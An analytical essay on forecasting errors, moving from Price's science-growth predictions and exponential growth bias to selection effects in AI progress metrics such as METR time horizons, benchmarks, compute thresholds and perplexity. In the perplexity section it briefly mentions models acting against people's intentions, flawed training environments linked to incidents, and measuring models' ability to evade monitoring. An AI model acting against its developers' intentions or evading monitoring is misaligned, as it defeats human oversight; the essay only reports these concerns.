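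Baker and Powell (2024), in *Scientists around the world report millions of new discoveries every year*, call Price's prediction perhaps the most stunningly wrong forecast in the study of science. They report that the number of papers has grown by 8% to 9% a year since 1980 and attribute this to the spread of universities, which pay for research partly out of students' fees. Future of Life Institute's *90% of All the Scientists That Ever Lived Are Alive Today* also concludes that science is still growing exponentially. But in 1965 Price expected a slowdown only in the most developed countries, and he thought developing ones would keep the world total on its old path. Growth in the world's papers is therefore stronger evidence against his 1963 book than against his later view.

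The number of scientists has grown differently from the number of papers. It rose by 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, according to Global Issues' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* (2021). At that rate, about 3.3% a year, it would double every 22 years instead of every 10 to 15. ALECSO's *number of researchers per million inhabitants by region* gives 1,105 researchers per million people worldwide in 2013 and 1,244 in 2019, a rise of 2% a year. In North America and Western Europe the figure rose by 1.7% a year, from about 4,020 to 4,460. Price was right that scientists could not keep multiplying at the old rate but wrong about a breakdown, since even the richest countries were still adding researchers a quarter of a century after his latest date.

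His book is well known among specialists. In their foreword to Price's *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the sociologist Robert Merton and the information scientist Eugene Garfield counted some 725 articles that cited the original edition. But it rarely appears alongside predictions of flying cars and infinite population, perhaps because Price warned that the surge he studied would slow down, and the usual complaint is that forecasters expect surges to continue.

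### How people extend recent growth

Finance offers better evidence than word lists because it has decades of survey data on investors' forecasts. *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compares six sources from 1963 to 2011, including Gallup interviews with individual investors, a survey of company finance chiefs and a tally of more than 120 investment newsletters.

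After prices had risen, investors expected them to rise further. In the Gallup data, an additional 20% rise over the past year was associated with an expected return about 1.8 percentage points higher over the next year. Recent returns influenced expectations most. Across the surveys, the market's return in a given quarter had on average only a tenth as much influence as its return in the same quarter a year later. Investors also acted on these beliefs, putting more money into share funds when they were optimistic.

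Greenwood and Shleifer converted the Gallup survey's expectations into percentages, which were highest in January 2000, at about 14%, and lowest in February 2009, at about 4%. American share prices began a long fall two months after the high and a long rise one month after the low. High expectations tended to precede low returns in all six sources, but the relation was statistically clear in only two. One of these, a University of Michigan survey, covered just 22 dates.

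Critics attribute this behaviour to technology forecasters, but optimism affects share prices and technologies differently. When investors expect shares to rise, they buy, and the higher price leaves less to gain. Optimism about computer chips does not make them harder to improve, and it may attract funding that helps.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 512 when the numbers were written in ascending order and 2,250 when they were written in descending order. The correct answer is 40,320. People appeared to work out the first few steps and extrapolate from those, which left them far short because the later steps add much more.

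In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiments on how people extrapolate exponential growth. They showed people a series of numbers or a graph and asked for a later value. It was not unusual for two-thirds of the answers to be less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to people beforehand did not help. Psychologists now call this underestimation exponential growth bias.

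*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a follow-up from 1978, summarises the model that described the answers. If a quantity really multiplies by e^b at each step, people continue it as if it multiplied by

αe^(βb)

where α is 1 or slightly more and β is usually below 0.2. Take the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 for the years 1971 to 1975, an example from *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. It multiplies by about 2.7 each year, so b is 1, and its value for 1980 is 22,026. With α at 1 and β at 0.2, a person would multiply by only 1.22 a year and arrive at about 400.

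The bias is much weaker for falling numbers. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977) reports that when experimenters inverted such series, so that the values shrank towards zero, about a quarter of the people shown numbers extrapolated them correctly. People may therefore foresee a steep fall in the price of solar panels more easily than a huge rise in their number, although the two trends go together.

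Exponential growth bias does not rule out a preference for surging variables, since a forecaster can choose a variable because it has surged and still underestimate its future growth. But the bias matters less when forecasters use a formula or a logarithmic scale. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias. A forecaster who draws an exponential as a straight line on a logarithmic scale therefore avoids most of the error that members of the public make. This may be one reason published curves have so often been too high while intuitive guesses are too low.

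### Regression to the mean

Even a forecaster with no psychological bias will tend to overestimate future growth if she picks a variable because it has grown fastest. An exceptionally high growth rate is usually due partly to luck, which does not carry over into the future.

Suppose she compares ten variables. Each has a lasting growth rate g, and these rates average 3% a year with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Over the period she observes, temporary influences such as a boom or a war add noise e, which averages zero and also has a standard deviation of 1 point. She sees only the sum:

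x = g + e

If g and e are independent and follow normal distributions, the best estimate of the lasting rate is

expected g = m + (x − m) × s²/(s² + n²)

where m is the average rate, s the standard deviation of the lasting rates and n that of the noise. The fraction is the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences. Here s and n are equal, so the fraction is one half, and the forecaster should expect a variable to keep only half of its lead over the average.

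The observed rates vary more than the lasting ones, with a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or 1.41 points. The largest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The fastest variable will therefore show growth of about

3 + 1.54 × 1.41 = 5.2% a year

and its expected lasting rate is

3 + 2.2/2 = 4.1% a year

Over thirty years, growth of 5.2% a year multiplies a quantity by 4.6, and growth of 4.1% multiplies it by 3.3. Extrapolating the higher rate therefore gives a forecast about 37% too high, even though the data are accurate and no trend has changed.

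The error grows with the number of candidates. The fastest of a hundred variables would appear to grow about 6.5% a year but then grow at about 4.8%, making a thirty-year forecast 65% too high. A longer record reduces the error because temporary influences partly cancel out. If using four times as many years cuts the noise to half a percentage point, a variable keeps four-fifths of its lead over the average, and the error for the fastest of ten falls to about 10%.

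The result fails if the forecaster picked the variable for a reason unrelated to its recent growth. The result also hardly matters when lasting differences in growth rates are much larger than the noise. For example, transistor counts were doubling every year while most economic quantities grew by a few per cent, and luck could not plausibly explain that gap.

In the opposite case, the formula understates the error. If a boom raises the annual growth of all ten variables by a percentage point, comparing them with one another will not reveal the boom, and a thirty-year forecast will be too high by roughly another third. Many quantities grew unusually fast between 1950 and 1973. The formula also does not allow for changes in the lasting growth rate. Walter Dupree and James West overestimated growth in American energy use by 2.4 points a year, more than twice the 1.1 points that picking the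 fastest of ten variables would explain. Most of their error came from the break in the trend after 1973.

### Toffler, O'Neill and Naisbitt

Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) argued that change was accelerating so fast that it would make people ill. According to Luu, Toffler tended to declare a trend important just as it was about to stop.

Toffler's main examples were population, economic output and the speed of travel. The growth of world population had peaked two years before the book appeared, and the speed record was last broken one year before. He expected the world's urban population to double in 11 years, but it took about 27. He said that economic output doubled every 15 years and strongly implied that it would keep doing so for at least 70, but growth in rich countries slowed sharply after 1973. He also cited, as evidence of acceleration, the observation that about 90% of all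 the scientists who ever lived were still alive. Price had made this observation famous, and had used it in a book about why the growth of science must slow down.

No other forecaster fits the critics' description as well. But his choices would have looked reasonable at the time, because all three trends had lasted for decades and he explained them by arguing that each technology makes the next one easier to invent.

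Gerard O'Neill, the Princeton physicist who had proposed cities in space, tried to avoid this mistake. In *2081*, published in 1981, he studied why earlier forecasters had failed. He concluded that most had expected too much social and political change and too little from technology, and had been especially slow to foresee spaceflight. Luu compares his approach to buying low and selling high, because O'Neill distrusted whatever had recently gone up a lot and looked for fields that others underrated.

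This led O'Neill to predict energy beamed from satellites by 2000, many space colonies by about 2010 and interstellar probes by 2025. None of these happened, and Luu found that none of the few predictions that could already be checked was correct. O'Neill had been promoting space colonies since 1974, so it is hard to know how much his method contributed to the choice.

Avoiding recent winners is not enough, because regression to the mean only partly closes the gap between slow and fast variables. In the example with ten variables, the slowest grew about 0.8% a year and has an expected lasting rate of 1.9%. It will probably grow faster than it has lately, but still more slowly than the average. A forecaster needs a specific reason to expect it to become one of the fastest.

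John Naisbitt openly chose trends by their salience. For *Megatrends* (1982), he measured how much space newspapers gave to each subject. He reasoned that a newspaper has a fixed amount of room for news, so a subject can gain space only if another loses it. Most of his predictions were too vague to score, and the one concrete prediction Luu found was wrong. Even so, Luu thought Naisbitt's broad picture, which included a shift from an industrial to an information society, was more accurate than those of almost all the other futurists in the review. Vague predictions are easier to get roughly right, so this is weak evidence for following the headlines, but O'Neill did worse by avoiding them.

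O'Neill described a better test than popularity or neglect. He argued that people could safely have predicted the car before anyone built a petrol engine, because steam would also have worked, but that nobody could reasonably have predicted radio. In Luu's view, O'Neill never gave a convincing reason to think that space colonies were like the car.

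## Selection effects in the metrics used for AI

The data available for extrapolating AI progress depend on which figures companies choose to publish, and on which tests researchers choose to write, which models they run and which results they keep. Statisticians call a distortion caused by such choices a selection effect. One example is survivorship bias, in which people judge a whole group by the members that lasted. Some selection effects make AI progress look faster than it is, and others make it look slower.

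### Missing compute figures

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but ended up auditing the data instead. The audit covers 62 models up to 12 August 2026. 27 are closed, meaning outsiders can use but not download them, and 35 are open-weight models that anyone can download.

| Public information | Closed models | Open-weight models |
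|---|---|---|
| Total | 27 | 35 |
| Training compute | 8 | 35 |
| METR time horizon | 26 | 0 |
| Both | 7 | 0 |

To estimate how much longer the time horizon gets when training compute doubles, a forecaster needs figures for time horizon and training compute from the same models. Only seven models in the sample have both, and none is from 2026, because the sample has no compute figure for any closed model released that year.

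A line through those seven models leaves out the latest gains from reinforcement learning and better algorithms. If a given amount of compute now produces a more capable model than it used to, forecasts based on the line will predict future abilities later than they arrive. The compute trend may also be too low, since the largest training run outsiders can estimate may not be the largest anyone has done.

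Missing figures also make old forecasts hard to score. After GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need much more training compute, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning at the same pace for much more than a year. Nobody outside OpenAI can check the prediction unless the company publishes a figure or enough detail to estimate one.

Costa's sample includes only historically important models and those needed for the planned analysis, and Costa lists four known models omitted from it. Developers also know their own compute, so they can study the relationship privately.

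### Changes to METR's tasks

METR replaced its original task set with a larger one in January 2026. Costa took seven models with horizons on both versions and fitted

log₂(new horizon) = a + b × log₂(old horizon)

If the new tasks had lengthened every model's horizon by the same percentage, b would be 1 and the doubling time would stay the same. Costa found that b was 1.206, so whenever the horizon doubles on the old tasks, it grows by a factor of 2^1.206, or 2.3, on the new ones. A doubling time of seven months would shrink to 5.8 months without any change in the models.

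Plotting old horizons for early models and new horizons for later ones would make some of this difference look like faster progress. But the new set contains more long tasks, so it may measure recent models better, in which case the old set made growth look too slow. METR avoided mixing the two by recalculating its whole trend on the new tasks, which hardly changed the doubling time since 2019.

Seven models are too few to determine the slope precisely. Its 95% range is 1.02 to 1.39, and leaving out a single model gives estimates from 1.13 to 1.28, depending on which one is dropped. Costa's method also treats the old horizons as exact, which by itself would tend to make the slope too low. Costa calculates that a study would need about 31 shared models to reliably detect a 10% departure from a slope of 1. METR changed its tasks again in November 2026, so comparing the newest horizons with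 earlier ones requires another link of this kind.

The scale matters too. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with their scores on a harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 1.31 with raw percentages and 0.98 with log-odds, which treat a rise from 90% to 95% as larger than one from 50% to 55%. The new test therefore seems to stretch the differences between models when scores are measured in percentages, but hardly to change them when scores are measured in log-odds.

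### Reliance on one organisation

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit (73%) came from METR. Only six came from peer-reviewed publications.

Those 52 results are not independent. METR reported horizons for 26 models at both 50% and 80% success rates, which makes 52, and all of them depend on the same tasks and the same human completion times. If models are improving faster at software than at other work, every horizon will reflect that, and testing more models on the same tasks will not reveal the problem.

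The 73% is itself partly a selection effect, because Costa wanted to connect compute with time horizons and so collected METR's horizons. Someone studying mathematics tests would have found different sources, and Costa makes no claim about AI evaluation as a whole. Still, anyone who extrapolates the time horizon depends on one organisation's choices, and an error in those choices could bias the trend in either direction.

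### How benchmarks enter and leave use

A benchmark, or standard test, is only informative for a few years. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the scores on MMLU.

| Model | Year | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 88.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 90.2% |

Guessing would score 25% on the MMLU benchmark. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% unless it was trained on the answers. Scores rose by 42.5 points in the first three years and by 3.8 in the next two, mainly because models were already answering most of the valid questions correctly. AI companies then stopped reporting MMLU scores. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often reach this stage within two years of release.

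Scores on any single benchmark eventually level off, but people who follow whichever benchmarks are popular will get the impression that progress continues. Researchers design new tests to be just beyond the best current models, and companies lose interest once scores level off, so the tests people discuss are usually those on which scores are rising fastest. Scores may also be too high because models saw a test's questions during training. Sarma and colleagues report evidence of such exposure across widely used tests.

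Choosing questions that models get wrong can also make progress look sudden. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly. It tries 1,000 questions, and a researcher builds a test from the 100 or so it misses. The model's score on the new test starts at zero. If the same model tries again, it will score about 90%, as will a new model that is no better. In practice, models miss some questions every time, so the effect is smaller, but it still makes early scores too low and later gains too large.

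Kelly and colleagues at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) from 544 questions that people find easy but that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The average dropped to 86% when models had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of each question. For comparison, a model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get five in a row right about 86% of the time. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and don't show how badly it can fail. Single-try scores therefore overstate how far people can rely on a model, but a constant overstatement would not change the rate of improvement.

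Most benchmarks also consist of tasks that are easy to grade. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. The benchmarks must therefore fail to measure something that matters for this work.

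That comparison covers only one organisation's tasks. Two Claude models also matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, and an average of 82% against a professional standard is not a poor result. Epoch AI gave these tasks only to recent models, so the results show how well models performed in November 2026 but not how quickly they had been improving.

### A curve that levelled off too soon

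The S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data in February 2026 shows how much a forecast can depend on the fitting method. They used 15 models, each of which had set a record when it came out, and minimised the squared error in minutes, whereas METR had minimised it in the logarithm of the horizon.

The two methods weight early models very differently. If a curve misses a two-hour horizon by 20%, the error is 24 minutes, or 576 when squared. If it puts a four-minute horizon at eight minutes, the error is four minutes, or 16 when squared. In logarithms, the squared error for the four-minute horizon is about fourteen times as large as the one for the two-hour horizon. The S-curve thus mainly describes the few most recent models, while METR's exponential describes the whole period since 2019.

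The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This is weak evidence about which is right, because METR's curve was not designed to minimise that error and has one fewer parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They also tested the curves only on the data used to fit them.

The fit put the turning point in June 2025 and implied a ceiling of only about twice the best horizon at that time. That horizon was between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes and GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling could not have been much above four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, also released in February 2026, exceeded that even at the bottom of its uncertainty range.

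Ge and colleagues also proposed a more detailed model, in which a model's horizon is

base ability × (1 + reasoning ability)

Each ability follows its own S-curve. Base ability passed its turning point in November 2024, and reasoning ability was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The resulting forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levelled off. But in November METR measured time horizons of about 40 hours.

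Their explanation for the growth could still be right, because overlapping S-curves can look exponential as long as new ones keep coming. Ge and colleagues pointed out that nobody can tell from the data whether another advance as large as reasoning will follow.

### Choosing which models to include

Many graphs of AI progress show only models that set a record. Luck probably contributed to these models' scores, as it does with variables picked for their fast growth, so the scores will tend to be slightly too high. This bias will tend to grow as companies release more models.

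Luck probably adds little to the growth in the best measured horizon as more models compete. Suppose luck typically moves a measured horizon by half a doubling, and the number of competing models rises from three to ten over three years. The luckiest of three equally good models would on average be 0.42 doublings above its true level, and the luckiest of ten 0.77. The difference is about a third of a doubling, while a horizon that doubles every four months doubles nine times in three years.

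Epoch AI selects models in four ways to see whether the choice affects its results. One way includes only models that set a record, and another includes the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether or not they set a record.

### Compute thresholds in law

When a company's legal duties depend on a number, the company has a reason to change that number. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target, named after the economist Charles Goodhart.

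The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, use a threshold of 10²⁶. Lawmakers chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do.

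A fixed compute threshold covers less of what models can do as algorithms improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year, though their data are consistent with anything from no fall to a fiftyfold fall. At the central rate, an ability that requires 10²⁶ operations today would require about 3 × 10²⁴ in two years, which is below even the lower European threshold.

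Developers could also deliberately stay under a threshold by training a large model and using its answers to train a smaller one, or by letting a model work longer on each question instead of training it more. If many did so, published compute figures would cluster just below the threshold, and compute would appear to grow more slowly than ability. Outsiders would struggle to notice this because so many closed models have no published compute figure. But the largest developers have little reason to limit their training compute because of the thresholds, since their biggest runs are already well above both. xAI's Grok 4 used about five times the American threshold and fifty times the European one.

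### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, perplexity. It is e^L, where L is a model's average error per token when it predicts text it has not seen. DeepMind's Chinchilla had a perplexity of about 6.9. Researchers measure perplexity after pre-training, before reinforcement learning begins.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods merely harness an intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. He published OpenAI's measurements going back to GPT-3.5, although they would help competitors judge the company's position. Developers could agree on common limits and promise not to cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI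 can get*, reports that eight days later two other OpenAI leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits and to require safeguards before each step up.

Perplexity has advantages over compute. It improves when algorithms get better, even if compute stays the same, and it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. It also isn't limited to a fixed set of questions, as an exam is.

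Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, whose 2020 work at OpenAI helped establish scaling laws, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve and, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the prediction error "an excellent research tool", but he sees three problems with using the error as a limit.

His main objection is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning. The following comparison combines figures from Lorica and from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

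| Model | Error at predicting text | Combined capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on perplexity could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, though they came out almost three years apart. Someone extrapolating perplexity in 2025 would have wrongly concluded that AI progress had nearly stopped. Critics of extrapolation usually expect a poor proxy to overstate progress, but this one would have understated it. Perplexity improved quickly again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

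Kaplan also argues that developers could easily evade the limit by changing their training in a way that raises the measured error without making the model less capable. For instance, a company could postpone some of the text training until after the official measurement. He also worries that limiting pre-training would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

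Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 500. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens, the error is 2.0 per token and the perplexity is 7.4. If another's splits it into 200, the error is 2.5 per token and the perplexity is 12.2. Measuring the error per character would solve this, but companies would still have to agree on a text that none of their models had seen. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement problem may explain the shape of OpenAI's graph, and that OpenAI admits to using only a small amount of unseen text.

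Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* suggests that perplexity misses much of the improvement in AI models. It compared open-weight reasoning models whose underlying pre-trained models had equal perplexity. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the same were true of closed models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would be exactly the same for closed models, especially if a limit gave companies a reason to concentrate on other ways of improving them.

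*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their error on ordinary web text and compared this ranking with the models' results on six difficult tests. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged only 0.36. Scaling laws predict well within a family of similar models, but these models differed in their designs and later training.

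Patel and colleagues then gave each model worked solutions written by stronger models and measured how well it predicted each token. They raised the correlation to 0.81 by combining several of these measurements and giving more weight to informative tokens. They had to choose the weights using scores from other tests, so the method still depends on benchmarks. If regulators adopted it, companies could also train their models on similar solutions.

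Kaplan instead proposes tracking perplexity together with a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Four measures would be harder to manipulate than one, although the speedup is difficult to measure even inside a company.

### When separate measures agree

Defenders of AI forecasts argue that several imperfect measures can support one another. Epoch AI found that the best score on its combined index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October of that year. The dates are six months apart and one acceleration is more than twice the other, but both came around the time developers introduced reasoning models.

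An apparent acceleration can also arise by chance. When Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on artificial data with perfectly steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A second measure with different tasks is therefore valuable.

How valuable it is depends on whether the measures make the same mistakes. If n tests each have a typical error s, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the squared error of their average is

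s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging ten tests with independent errors reduces the typical error to 32% of a single test's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 74%, and even an unlimited number of tests would leave 71%. AI benchmarks share some errors, since most consist of well-defined questions with checkable answers.

Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument about forecasts. They think the evidence for earlier general AI is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year. But the researchers and the market traders had seen the same new AI models and read many of the same forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

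### How a combined index works

Ho and colleagues explain the method behind Epoch AI's index. They collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill only about a fifth of the possible combinations. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A high slope means scores rise quickly around that point. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, GPT-4 (capability 1.60) should score 12% and GPT-5 (capability 2.65) should score 90%.

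A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Models that never took the same test can then be compared. If an old model took only an easy test and a new one only a hard test, models that took both show how much harder the second test is. After everyone abandons a test, its results still anchor the scale, so the index can track progress for longer than any single test.

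The calculation uses neither release dates nor compute, but capability at the frontier still rose in a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. It also tracked METR's results. Ho and colleagues converted capability into a time horizon in minutes with

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

They fitted this formula to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62%.

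The formula can also be checked against later results. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a capability of 2.65. Adding 0.55 a year gives about 3.36 in late November 2026, which converts to 41 hours. Uncertainty in the growth rate gives a range of 26 to 73 hours. METR measured about 40 hours. One accurate forecast could be luck, and METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but the index did much better than the seven-month doubling time, which implied about 6 hours.

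### What an index cannot fix

An index measures only what its benchmarks test. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra tied on one index but differed by 17 points on Epoch AI's own work. If companies train their models to do well on an index's benchmarks, the index will rise.

It also reduces many skills to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse. The ranking therefore depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count twice without adding any new questions.

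The units also come from the assumed formula. Scores can show that one model is better than another, but only the formula determines whether the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is as large as some later step. With a different curve, the straight line could bend up or down. It is also hard to estimate the difficulty of a new benchmark when almost every model scores near zero, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones.

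Finally, the index has a margin of error that graphs of record scores can hide. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 154 on Epoch AI's rescaled version, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, that range covers about six months of progress.

### Fragile metrics and slow progress

A forecast based on a fragile metric could be either too high or too low. To argue that progress is slower than it looks, a critic needs to show that the errors mostly exaggerate it. Several errors understate it: old benchmarks reach their ceilings, perplexity stayed almost flat while models improved, and missing compute figures can hide the largest training runs.

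Even a large error in the growth rate may not change the general picture. If the slope of 1.206 between METR's first two versions came entirely from the choice of tasks, and the same distortion affects the newest results, correcting for it would lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 4.3. The horizon would still grow almost sevenfold a year.

Some evidence does not depend on these scales. When a model proves a difficult theorem, mathematicians can check the proof without knowing the model's time horizon or its score on any index.

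Tests that current models are still far from solving would give better evidence of a slowdown. If successive models stopped improving on several such tests, built by different organisations from different kinds of work, the plateau would be hard to attribute to tests that were too easy or to one organisation's choice of tasks.
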